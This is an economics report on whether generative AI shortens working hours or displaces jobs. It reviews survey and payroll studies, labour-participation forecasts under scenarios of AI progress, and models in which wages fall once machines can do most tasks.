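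One trial put more than 900 workers at 33 companies on a four-day week for six months. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the workers wanted to continue and that none of the companies planned to stop. Companies that supplied figures said revenue grew by 8 per cent during the trial and was 38 per cent higher than in the same period a year earlier.

Growth of 38 per cent is too large to attribute to a day off, and the companies were probably growing fast already. The economists who studied the European reforms warn in a CEPR column that trials which companies choose to join may not identify the effects of a shorter week. The trials also tested whether people could do the same work in less time, not whether an employer who needed a fifth less labour would shorten the week or dismiss a fifth of the staff.

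Schawbel has studied the four-day week for seven years and favours it, but he doubts that AI will bring it about. In 2018 he led a survey of 3,000 employees, in which 45 per cent thought they could finish their work in five hours a day if they weren't interrupted, yet many worked more than 40 hours a week. He argues that American companies use new technology to produce more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, gives the example of Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who said that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and "now I can get 20 hours of work".

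Schawbel points out that the American work week has shortened by only four hours since 1950. Most of the decline came before then, but his comparison is still a fair reply to executives who expect AI to shorten the week automatically.

Shorter weeks face obstacles besides employers' preferences. Spencer (2026), in *Work time reduction*, notes that a business may lose revenue if it closes for an extra day, or have to hire more staff to stay open. Workers who are short of money may also resist, because a four-day week could cut an hourly worker's income by a fifth while housing and energy costs are high. Unions are weaker than when they won earlier cuts in hours, and governments want growth. Britain's Labour government has opposed four-day week trials in the public sector.

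Spencer concludes that a large and lasting reduction in working hours will need pressure from unions and governments. The American and French cases support him, since a government campaign or law caused the large cuts of 1933 and 2000. Tabarrok's extra holidays would also need government action, and hourly workers would gain from them only if employers had to pay for the days off.

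## Working hours among people who use AI, 2023 to 2026

American workers report that generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, saves them a little under an hour a week. That saving could lead to shorter weeks, slack at work, more output or fewer jobs. So far there is some evidence of slack and extra work but very little of shorter weeks, and the evidence on jobs is hard to interpret.

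### Slack at work in South Korea

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,512 South Korean workers conducted in May and June 2025. Respondents gave the hours they spent at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Those who used AI also estimated how it had changed the time each of their main tasks took, and how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100.

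About 37 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users reported working 3.8 per cent less time on average, or 1.4 per cent less across all workers. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20 per cent. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8 per cent.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. In a 40-hour week, that increase is about 31 minutes, only about a third of the 91 minutes that the reported 3.8 per cent saving would free. Suh and Oh don't reconcile the two figures. Some of the leisure may also be unwanted, since workers waiting for their next assignment are idle too.

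They also found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved and the change in their output. This is weaker evidence of slack than it seems. Suppose one worker uses AI to write the usual ten reports in four days, while another spends the usual five days and writes twelve. The first reports a time saving and no extra output, and the second reports the reverse. A workforce that includes both, along with many people whom AI hardly affects, could show no correlation even though average output had risen. The answers about output are also odd, because more than a third of users said they now produced less, and two fifths of those blamed their inexperience with the tools.

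If workers who use AI do have slack, they resemble Rosenband's papermakers, who had fixed daily quotas. Suh and Oh suggest that many salaried workers also have fixed targets, so they can finish early without losing pay. But the papermakers defended their quotas together, while an office worker who finishes early keeps the free time only until a manager notices and raises the target.

### No change in Danish records

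For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. They matched the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, so they could check what workers reported. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, marketing, law and teaching.

The two economists compared how hours and earnings changed for chatbot users and non-users after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no difference as of December 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result also held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

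Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3 per cent in the first version of their study. If users had reduced their recorded hours by the full 3 per cent, the fall would have been large enough to detect, but a fall half that size could have gone unnoticed. Slack, the "dark leisure" that some Metaculus forecasters expect, also wouldn't appear in the records.

Asked what they did with the time AI saved them, 85 per cent of Danish users said they did other tasks, about 30 per cent spent longer on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. (They could give more than one answer.) Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. About 17 per cent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had entirely new tasks, compared with 8 per cent of those whose employers did not. Teachers, for example, now check for homework that students wrote with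 AI. A tenth of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them more work.

Using chatbots did not raise workers' pay. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT did. Rigid pay scales can't fully explain the lack of a gain, because Humlum and Vestergaard found none even among software developers and marketers, who negotiate pay individually. They compare the result with the 1980s, when people who used computers at work also earned more, largely because better-paid people were more likely to have one.

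The Danish data are also relevant to the fear that AI is eliminating jobs for beginners. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of roughly 8 per cent, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, based on the largest effect consistent with their data. This comparison would not capture the effect of employers who stopped hiring beginners because they *expected* AI to do the work.

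### Longer and busier days in the United States

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using data from the American Time Use Survey, in which each person accounts for one day in 15-minute blocks. It compares 2022 with 2023, using a ranking of occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with the work. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

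That is a tenth of the average working week, which is hard to believe for ChatGPT's first year. Jiang and colleagues know how exposed each occupation was to AI, but not whether anyone in their sample used it. The gap between occupations would also have widened if hours had fallen in the least exposed jobs. One-day diaries are noisy, and office work was still changing after the pandemic.

Their results for 2004 to 2023 are smaller. For those years, they measured exposure by how closely an occupation's tasks matched recent AI patents. The same step up the ranking went with 2.25 more hours a week, or 1.15 when they compared each occupation with itself over time. For most of the period, the patents covered inventions such as auto-completion and Apple's multi-touch gestures, so these figures may mostly reflect the spread of computers and smartphones.

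Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for longer days. The first is the substitution effect, since hourly pay was higher in jobs that AI complements. The second is monitoring. When people began working from home in 2020, hours grew more in jobs that were more exposed to AI surveillance tools. The third is weak bargaining power. Days lengthened most where a few employers dominated hiring, or where competition forced firms to pass their gains on to customers. Workers there did not gain enough from AI to want more time off. That is also the usual explanation for long hours during Engels' pause, although the higher hourly pay in jobs that AI complements does not fit that period.

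AI can also make a day busier without making it longer. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes eight months at an American technology company with 200 employees. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, according to a blog post by Willison (2026). Ye watched people work and conducted more than 40 interviews.

Ye told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that employees took on work that colleagues used to do. They sent prompts to AI over lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running during meetings. Many found this exciting at first, but later said they felt stretched and less able to disengage from work. Ye warns that managers may come to expect the extra effort.

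This resembles the end of Saint Monday on a much smaller scale, with work filling pauses during the day instead of a weekly day off. But the study covers one firm and has no comparison group, so it can't show how common the pattern is or how much of it AI caused.

### Why the results disagree

The Korean, Danish and Berkeley findings conflict less than they appear to, because paid hours can stay the same while one person does less during the day and another does unpaid work with AI at night. Employers' records miss both changes. A time diary should include the evening work, which may be one reason Jiang and colleagues find longer hours, although evening work could hardly account for 3.75 hours a week.

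Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate how much AI helps them when they report it themselves. Workers may also be reluctant to say that they spend the saved time on breaks. The Danish survey asked them about breaks directly, while Suh and Oh could compare time at work with time spent working, which may be why Suh and Oh found more slack.

Another problem is that early adopters may not be typical of workers in general. The company that Ranganathan and Ye studied offered AI subscriptions to all its staff but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. People who take up a new tool voluntarily are often those who look for more to do. In Korea, too, more motivated workers were more likely to use AI. Reluctant employees whose bosses insist on AI might respond differently.

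The results also depend on who controls the time saved. A worker with a fixed target can keep that time as slack, and an ambitious one may use it to impress the boss. An employer who can see the saving can raise the target or hire fewer people. Slack may therefore be most common early on, before managers learn how long a task takes with AI.

### American hours and jobs in late 2026

None of these studies covers 2026, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports an average private-sector work week of 34.4 hours in November 2026. Payrolls shrank by just 6,000 jobs that month, and unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier.

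The unemployment rate was lower even though about as many people had jobs as a year earlier, while the participation rate had fallen from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent. The bureau adopted new population estimates in January, which may explain part of that fall, and participation has changed little since.

Industry figures for October from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give a closer view of the office work that AI can help with:

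| US industry | Weekly hours, Oct. 2025 | Weekly hours, Oct. 2026 | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private industries | 34.2 | 34.4 | +0.7% |
| Information | 37.3 | 37.0 | −4.2% |
| Financial activities | 37.5 | 37.5 | −1.1% |
| Professional and business services | 36.6 | 36.8 | +1.2% |

Of these industries, only information, which includes software publishing, data processing, film and telecommunications, saw both weekly hours and jobs fall. Its total hours dropped by about 5 per cent. By the method that Neumann and colleagues used for factories, shorter weeks account for about 16 per cent of the drop and job cuts for the rest, almost the same split as in American manufacturing in the 2000s.

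AI is only one possible cause of the 119,000 job losses. Telecommunications and film, which have problems of their own, account for nearly half of them. Employment also fell by 1.1 per cent in computer systems design and by 3.3 per cent in business support services, which include call centres. But it was flat in accounting and rose by 1.9 per cent in legal services, even though AI can do a good deal of legal work.

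Figures by occupation would be a better guide than figures by industry, because an industry's workforce also includes people whose jobs AI barely touches. In October 2026, unemployment was 2.1 per cent among managers and professionals and 3.7 per cent among office and administrative staff, compared with 3.9 per cent overall before seasonal adjustment. There are no year-earlier figures because a government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting these data in October 2025.

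### When AI does the whole job

The studies of users mostly concern AI that helps people who keep their jobs. A saving of 3 per cent is 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, so it takes about 33 workers to save the equivalent of one full-time job. Because that time is spread across 33 people, an employer can't easily recover it by dismissing anyone. If software instead did all of one worker's job, the employer could stop paying for the same 40 hours at once.

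Handloom weavers went through both stages, first with spinning machines and then with power looms. A survey of weavers in the 1790s would probably have found high pay and ample leisure, but it would not have helped predict their earnings a generation later.

Surveys of users would also be slow to show workers being replaced. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their 2024 sample from people employed in the 11 occupations that June, so anyone who had already left was missing from the comparison of users with non-users. They also used the records to follow former employees of the surveyed workplaces, and found no sign that firms encouraging chatbots had pushed people out. But a translation agency could lose its customers to AI without adopting it, and comparing adopters with other firms would then understate the harm. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were very small up to 2024, partly because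 99.5 per cent of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings.

The new tasks may not last either. About a quarter involved integrating AI into a firm's existing work, and much of that integration needs doing only once. A third involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. If AI systems become more reliable, employers will need fewer people to check their output.

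## What forecasts of AI displacement assume about hours

Surveys of people who use AI can't show what will happen if it takes over whole jobs, so forecasters rely on judgement, models and past cases. Most forecasters predict how many people will work but not how many hours each will work. Yet shorter hours could reduce total work by about as much as the job losses they expect.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

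One of the most detailed forecasts for the United States comes from a survey led by Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

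Participants forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first according to their own view of AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer, paralegal, bookkeeper or call-centre worker can outperform AI by the end of 2030. AI finishes years of research in days, weeks or months, and costs no more than a human professional. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home faster than most people, and can do every task in an advanced factory. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use it. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent.

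The participation rate was 62 per cent in February 2026. The economists' median forecasts were:

| Assumed AI progress | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Own view | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Economists were very uncertain about the rate in the rapid scenario. The typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that it would be below 45.5 per cent in 2050 and the same chance that it would be above 61 per cent.

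The researchers estimate AI's share of the decline in participation by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one. Participation falls by 7 percentage points with rapid progress and by 2.8 with slow progress, so they attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is 60 per cent of the fall in the rapid scenario, which they describe as roughly half. Among 270 million adults, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

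AI's share of the decline could be larger, because even the slow scenario includes AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The Congressional Budget Office projects a participation rate of about 62.2 per cent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Economists who expect 59.2 per cent in the slow scenario must therefore expect some displacement by AI, or much more decline from ageing or other causes than the budget office does.

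The 55 per cent figure also depends on a statistical adjustment. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, and the economists who finished were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Giving more weight to experienced and North American economists lowered the median from 58 per cent to 55.

### What the economists disagree about

Two economists who both assume rapid AI progress can still disagree about its economic effects. One might expect 60 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, and the other 45 per cent. They can also disagree about the pace of AI, by giving the rapid scenario different probabilities.

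The Forecasting Research Institute measured the sources of variance in economists' participation forecasts. For 2050, disagreement about outcomes within the same scenario accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for only 0.2 per cent. Most of the rest comes from individual economists' uncertainty. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about how the economy will respond to capable AI.

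The result for 2050 is weaker than it looks, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to the end of 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the method would count this as disagreement about economic effects. The forecasts for 2030 are a better test, and they still support the researchers' conclusion. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 12 per cent of the variance in those forecasts, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities again accounts for 0.2 per cent.

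A second panel of economists, surveyed in February and March 2026, gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 per cent, twice that of the first group, but their median forecast for participation in 2050 under that scenario was also 55 per cent.

### Fewer workers or shorter weeks

The survey covered fifteen economic outcomes but not hours per worker. Its only question about hours concerned the share of working time people spend using generative AI.

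A fall in participation from 62 to 55 per cent means 11 per cent fewer workers per adult, if the unemployment rate stays the same. Now suppose that nobody loses a job but hours per worker fall by 0.4 per cent a year, close to the long-run trend that Boppart and Krusell found for hours per head. Over the 24 years to 2050, hours would fall to:

0.996^24 ≈ 0.91, or 91 per cent of their present level

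Labour input, the total number of hours worked, would fall by 9 per cent without any job losses. For 1,000 adults who start with a 40-hour week, and ignoring unemployment, the possibilities are:

| In 2050 | People working | Hours per week | Total hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 620 | 40 | 24,800 | 0 |
| Lower participation only | 550 | 40 | 22,000 | −11% |
| Shorter weeks only | 620 | 36.3 | 22,500 | −9% |
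| Both | 550 | 36.3 | 20,000 | −19% |

A decline of 0.4 per cent a year would be fast for the United States, where hours per worker have fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year since 1985. In Germany they fell by almost 0.6 per cent a year. But in the rapid scenario, economists also expect unusually fast productivity growth, of 3.2 per cent a year up to 2030 and 4 per cent by the late 2040s. At those rates, output per hour would be about 2.4 times as high in 2050 as in 2025. With the long-run hours elasticity of −0.15, hours per worker would fall by 12 per cent, slightly more than participation.

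That estimate assumes pay keeps up with productivity. In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour's share of output to fall from about 55 to 45 per cent, which would leave workers with a smaller pay rise. Hours per worker would then fall by about 10 per cent.

The economists' forecasts of output and productivity also imply that total hours would fall in the rapid scenario. For the late 2040s, they expect output to grow by 3.5 per cent a year and output per hour by 4 per cent, so total hours would shrink by the difference, about 0.5 per cent a year. Falling participation would account for nearly 0.4 points of that if the adult population stayed constant. If the population grew by 0.3 per cent a year, hours per worker would also have to fall by about 0.4 per cent a year. The economists may not have intended this, since the forecasts are medians from separate questions and the productivity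 figure covers only businesses outside farming.

#### What goes wrong when forecasters leave out hours

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that total hours will fall by 19 per cent but assumes that the working week will stay at 40 hours. The forecaster would then predict that about 120 of the 1,000 adults will lose their jobs. If the week actually shortens to 36.3 hours, only 70 stop working. A forecaster who uses participation to measure labour input would make the reverse mistake, predicting a fall of 11 per cent when total hours fall by 19 per cent.

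Forecasters can also easily count the same decline twice. Boppart and Krusell's trend is for hours per head, so it already includes earlier retirement and longer schooling. A forecaster who applies the trend to people with jobs, and then subtracts a fall in participation caused by retirement, counts the retirement twice. The last row of the table is correct only if the 0.4 per cent refers to hours per worker.

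Forecasters can also double-count by treating everyone who leaves the labour force as displaced. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the fall it attributes to AI as lost jobs, but one economist in the survey wrote that AI might make people so wealthy that they prefer leisure. The economists also expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 points in 2030. Some people who leave work because they can afford to would therefore be part of the income effect. An hours elasticity for the whole population already includes them, so a forecaster who uses one and also adds them as displaced workers counts them twice.

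### A model in which losses come before gains

The timing of job losses also matters. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the two "margins" of work are work on existing products and work on new ones, rather than the number of jobs and the hours per worker.

In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing and human checking together cost less than having a person do it. Checking takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task. As AI improves, firms hand over more tasks and need fewer hours of labour for each unit they produce. Lower costs let firms sell more, and entrepreneurs develop more new products. Hired hours recover when the extra sales and new products create as much work as AI has saved.

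The savings come first because a company can use AI to answer customers' questions long before it finds more customers. A new product also takes time to develop, and its founder does most of the early work without being on a payroll. In the main version with slow adjustment, firms close the gap between their current and desired output at a rate of 20 per cent a year.

If computing efficiency suddenly rises by 50 per cent, the labour saved on existing products cuts hired hours by 4.75 per cent. Hiring to develop new products immediately adds back 0.17 percentage points, and total hours recover after about three years. If firms could expand sales at once, hours would initially fall by only 0.07 per cent. Nearly all of the early loss therefore occurs because firms expand sales slowly. If the improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall to a low of 0.23 per cent below their starting level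 after about four years and recover after about seven.

The historical evidence is stronger for the early losses than for the later gains. Esposito and Zhang compare 84 American industries during the spread of computers, using patents to measure their exposure to automation. By 1982, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with job losses at established firms equal to 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment. By 1998, it was also associated with a gain of about 6 per cent at newer firms, but the standard error was 7 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

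They find no clear difference between more and less exposed industries from the release of ChatGPT to early 2026. This is consistent with the slow version of their model, but also with AI having had no effect on total employment. Delays in recording new work could make early losses look worse than they are. If new work takes one to three years on average to appear in payroll data, the recorded low point would be 0.6 to 1.0 per cent below the starting level instead of 0.23 per cent. A forecaster who extended that early fall would predict too much displacement.

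#### How the income effect changes the result

In the model, people's willingness to work depends on pay and on how much they already consume:

change in hours ≈ 0.5 × (change in real wage − σ × change in consumption)

The number σ sets the strength of the income effect. After 15 years, the same improvement in AI has these results when firms can adjust sales at once:

| Income effect | Real wage | Consumption | Hired hours |
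|---|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | +4.7% | +9.0% | +2.3% |
| Partial (σ = 0.6) | +4.4% | +6.5% | +0.3% |
| Strong (σ = 1) | +4.3% | +5.5% | −0.6% |

With slow adjustment, the results after 15 years are almost the same. People in the last row work less and consume more, so lower hours don't necessarily mean AI has made them worse off.

Esposito and Zhang use σ = 0.6 as their main case, partly because studies of lottery winners find that people earn less after a windfall. But this income effect is much weaker than the long-run history of working hours suggests. If people live on their wages and spend what they earn, the formula implies an hours elasticity of:

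0.5 × (1 − σ) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × σ)

At σ = 0.6, the elasticity is +0.15, so people work more as their pay rises. At σ = 1, it is zero. σ would have to be about 1.5 to match the historical elasticity of −0.15. With that value, hours fall by roughly 2 per cent under the wage and consumption gains in the last row.

Lottery studies may be a better guide to individual choices, since the historical decline in hours also reflects laws and union agreements. But the model's prediction that hours will recover depends on a weaker income effect than the historical pattern suggests.

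The model also assumes that people always have to check AI's work, which fits poorly with a scenario in which robots work without human guidance. Models of full automation drop this assumption and can give very different results for wages.

### Using history as a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the usual outcome in similar past cases, and adjust it for whatever is different about the new case. For hours, they could combine a productivity forecast with the range of past elasticities of hours to output per hour. If output per hour rises 2.4-fold by 2050, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 37 hours at the elasticity since 1980 (−0.08), or to about 31 hours at the elasticity from 1860 to 1980 (−0.3).

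Even this wide range probably understates the uncertainty, because there are few independent cases. Boppart and Krusell's data cover 25 countries, but the western European countries that adopted a 48-hour week after the First World War are closer to one case than to many. If we count each major wave of technology as one case, there are about three. Hours probably rose during early industrialization, fell sharply between about 1870 and the mid-twentieth century, and have changed much less in the computer age. We can't infer a usual response to new technology from three cases with different outcomes.

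The evidence before 1850 also comes mainly from England, and studies often rely on the same data. Several use Clark's day wages or Allen's basket of goods, so an error in either could affect every study that uses it. Denmark provides some independent evidence.

Past productivity growth was slow as well. World output per hour has grown by about 1.4 per cent a year since 1800, less than half the rate that economists expect in the rapid scenario. The American working week took about sixty years to fall from 60 hours to 40. In the rapid scenario, productivity would double in about twenty years. If customs and contracts changed no faster than before, hours would lag behind productivity, and employers might cut more jobs in the meantime.

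History is also an incomplete guide because many of the largest cuts in hours needed laws or strikes. A forecaster who uses the elasticity from 1860 to 1980 assumes that workers and governments will act as they did then. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about six policies, including retraining, a basic income and guaranteed jobs, but none would shorten the standard working week.

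Historical comparisons of the participation rate can also mislead. The researchers note that the American rate was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s, when fewer women had paid jobs. Many women without jobs then had employed husbands. If layoffs brought participation back to that level, the effect on family incomes could be very different.

### Reasons to expect continuity or a break

Economists who expect only gradual change often point out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists also mention ageing populations, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Some add that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

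Another reason to expect continuity is that people have repeatedly moved into new kinds of work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

The argument for a break from the historical pattern is that AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people with many others, whereas AI in the rapid scenario can do most mental and physical work. It could also speed up research, so that better AI helps to produce still better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a 2024 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

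Some experts expect participation to fall much further than the typical economist does. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for 2050 among computer scientists in the second panel was 50 per cent, and a quarter of them expected 30 per cent or less.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to use the AI in the rapid scenario. By at least one measure, adoption has also been faster than it was for personal computers. According to Esposito and Zhang, 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI at work by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after the release of GPT-2, an early language model. Personal computers took sixteen years to reach that level. But starting to use a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around it.

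Some of the economists' forecasts are hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario. The economists expect information, finance and business services to employ about 20 per cent of the labour force in 2050, the same share as now, even though AI could outperform people in many of those jobs from 2030. That would require a great deal of new work, strict limits on AI, or customers who prefer to deal with people.

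Another possible explanation, which the Forecasting Research Institute suggests, is that participants stayed too close to the past data displayed prominently beside the survey questions. If so, their forecasts partly restate the base rate and provide little independent support for it.

Median forecasts also fail to reflect a small chance of a large change. Suppose a forecaster sees an 86 per cent chance that participation will be 59 per cent in 2050 and a 14 per cent chance that it will be 30 per cent. The median is 59 per cent, the same as if the forecaster had ruled out the lower figure, while the average is 55 per cent. History is even less useful for predicting the working week after such a large fall in participation, because past hours elasticities come from economies in which employers still needed most people's labour.

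## If wages stop following productivity

The long fall in working hours depended on rising pay, and pay rose because employers needed scarce labour to produce more. If AI can do nearly every task, output could grow without raising the demand for labour, and most people would have no extra income to let them work less.

### Why productivity used to raise pay

Economists use "capital" for everything productive other than labour, such as tools, factories and computers. Until now, capital has needed people to operate it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers as an example. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less for its owner, while people who can swing one become more valuable. The rich therefore raised other people's wages by investing.

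Wages could take a long time to catch up with productivity, as they did during Engels' pause. But capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell also cites a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour in the United States.

A robot that needs no operator supplies its own labor, so the thousandth robot may be nearly as useful as the hundredth, and a firm that buys more of them has no reason to bid up wages. Trammell expects nearly all income to go to owners of capital once machines can do all work.

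### Wages as machines take over tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how complex each is for a machine. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Production needs every task, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

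At first, people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and they earn more than machines. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches:

capital ÷ (capital + labour)

One unit of capital here is enough machinery to do one worker's work. Beyond this point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines. Output is then:

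output = A × (capital + labour)

where A is productivity. An extra worker adds as much as an extra machine, so each earns A.

One of their examples has ten units of capital per worker, which puts the threshold at 10/11, or 91 per cent of tasks. Their formulas give these results if the wage without machines is 1:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
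| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this example, wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over the first four fifths of tasks, then fall back to where they started over the next tenth. The drop is so steep because tasks in the example are very hard to substitute for one another. But for any fixed amount of capital, wages in the model rise and then fall as automation spreads. A long record of automation raising pay is therefore weak evidence that further automation will do the same.

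In practice, owners would also build more machines, which makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh simulate this race at four speeds:

| Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow by about 2 per cent a year, like output |
| Machines take over everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
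| Machines take over everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| A rapid burst, then slow progress | Collapse, then begin to recover around year nine |

Their starting values imply that the wage after a collapse is about 64 per cent below its initial level. But output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year if machines take over everything within 20 years.

### A ceiling and a floor

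Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, measures machines by their computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He shows that once AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing, machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If they do the supplementary work too, then:

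output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

a worker's wage = A × computing power needed to replace that worker

If AI can do an accountant's job for $15 an hour, no firm will pay an accountant more than $15. Wages in supplementary jobs that stay with people are limited in the same way, because firms would automate those jobs if wages rose above the cost of using AI. Output keeps growing with computing power while wages level off, so the labour share falls towards zero.

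Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way, so firms outside the zone would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn in it.

This floor is lower than it sounds. He starts from an economy where people do all the work without computing power, so the floor is what they could produce on their own. In Korinek and Suh's example, the floor is the wage of 1.0, not the 6.8 that people earned when machines did most tasks and labour was still scarce, so the two results are compatible. The floor also protects workers only as a group, so people with a particular skill can still lose most of their income.

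Even the floor can fail if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also uses. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful. When they add a scarce resource that earns a tenth of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

### Two households

Neither model predicts working hours, because both fix the amount of labour people supply. A hypothetical example shows how hours could respond and why the average could be misleading.

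A hypothetical country has two households, owners who have all the capital and renters who have none. Each household works 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, and the renters need $48,000 a year for rent, food and other essentials. AI then triples the country's output and cuts the hourly wage to $20.

| | Owners before | Owners after | Renters before | Renters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
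| Wages | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| Income from capital | $80,000 | $552,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total income | $140,000 | $552,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 |

The owners can afford to stop working, but the renters have to work more because essentials that once took 1,600 hours to earn ($48,000 ÷ $30) now take 2,400. Allen and Weisdorf applied the same arithmetic to farm workers.

Total hours fall by 40 per cent and output per hour rises fivefold, which gives an hours elasticity of −0.32. That is close to the figure for 1860 to 1980, when workers' pay rose and their hours fell. Here, the only household still employed works more hours a year and has less money, but an economist who saw only the totals might conclude that the old pattern had returned.

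A transfer of $8,000, or 1.4 per cent of the owners' income, would let the renters go back to 2,000 hours and still pay for essentials. If they can't find the extra 400 hours of work, they will depend on such a transfer. A tax on wages would be a poor way to fund it, since total wages have fallen from $120,000 to $48,000. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on labour may bring in less just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

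The outcome also depends on prices. If AI made their essentials a third cheaper, the renters would need to work only 1,600 hours again. The price of manufactured goods could easily fall that much, but rent in a crowded city might not.

Ownership in reality is less extreme than in the example, but many people would be in the renters' position. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which he expects to gain little from automation.

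### Are workers like horses?

Engines replaced horses on farms and roads, and most horses were never put to other work. A common reply to comparing workers with horses is that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning something they do less badly than everything else, and can earn a living from it.

Comparative advantage ensures that work has some value, but not that it pays enough to live on. Suppose a horse does $10 worth of work a day and costs $6 to feed and stable. If tractors cut the value of its work to $4, the horse is still useful, but its owner loses $2 a day by keeping it. Horses also couldn't move to an area without tractors, because they needed land that people wanted for other purposes. Restrepo's floor therefore fails for horses, and it could fail for people for the same reason.

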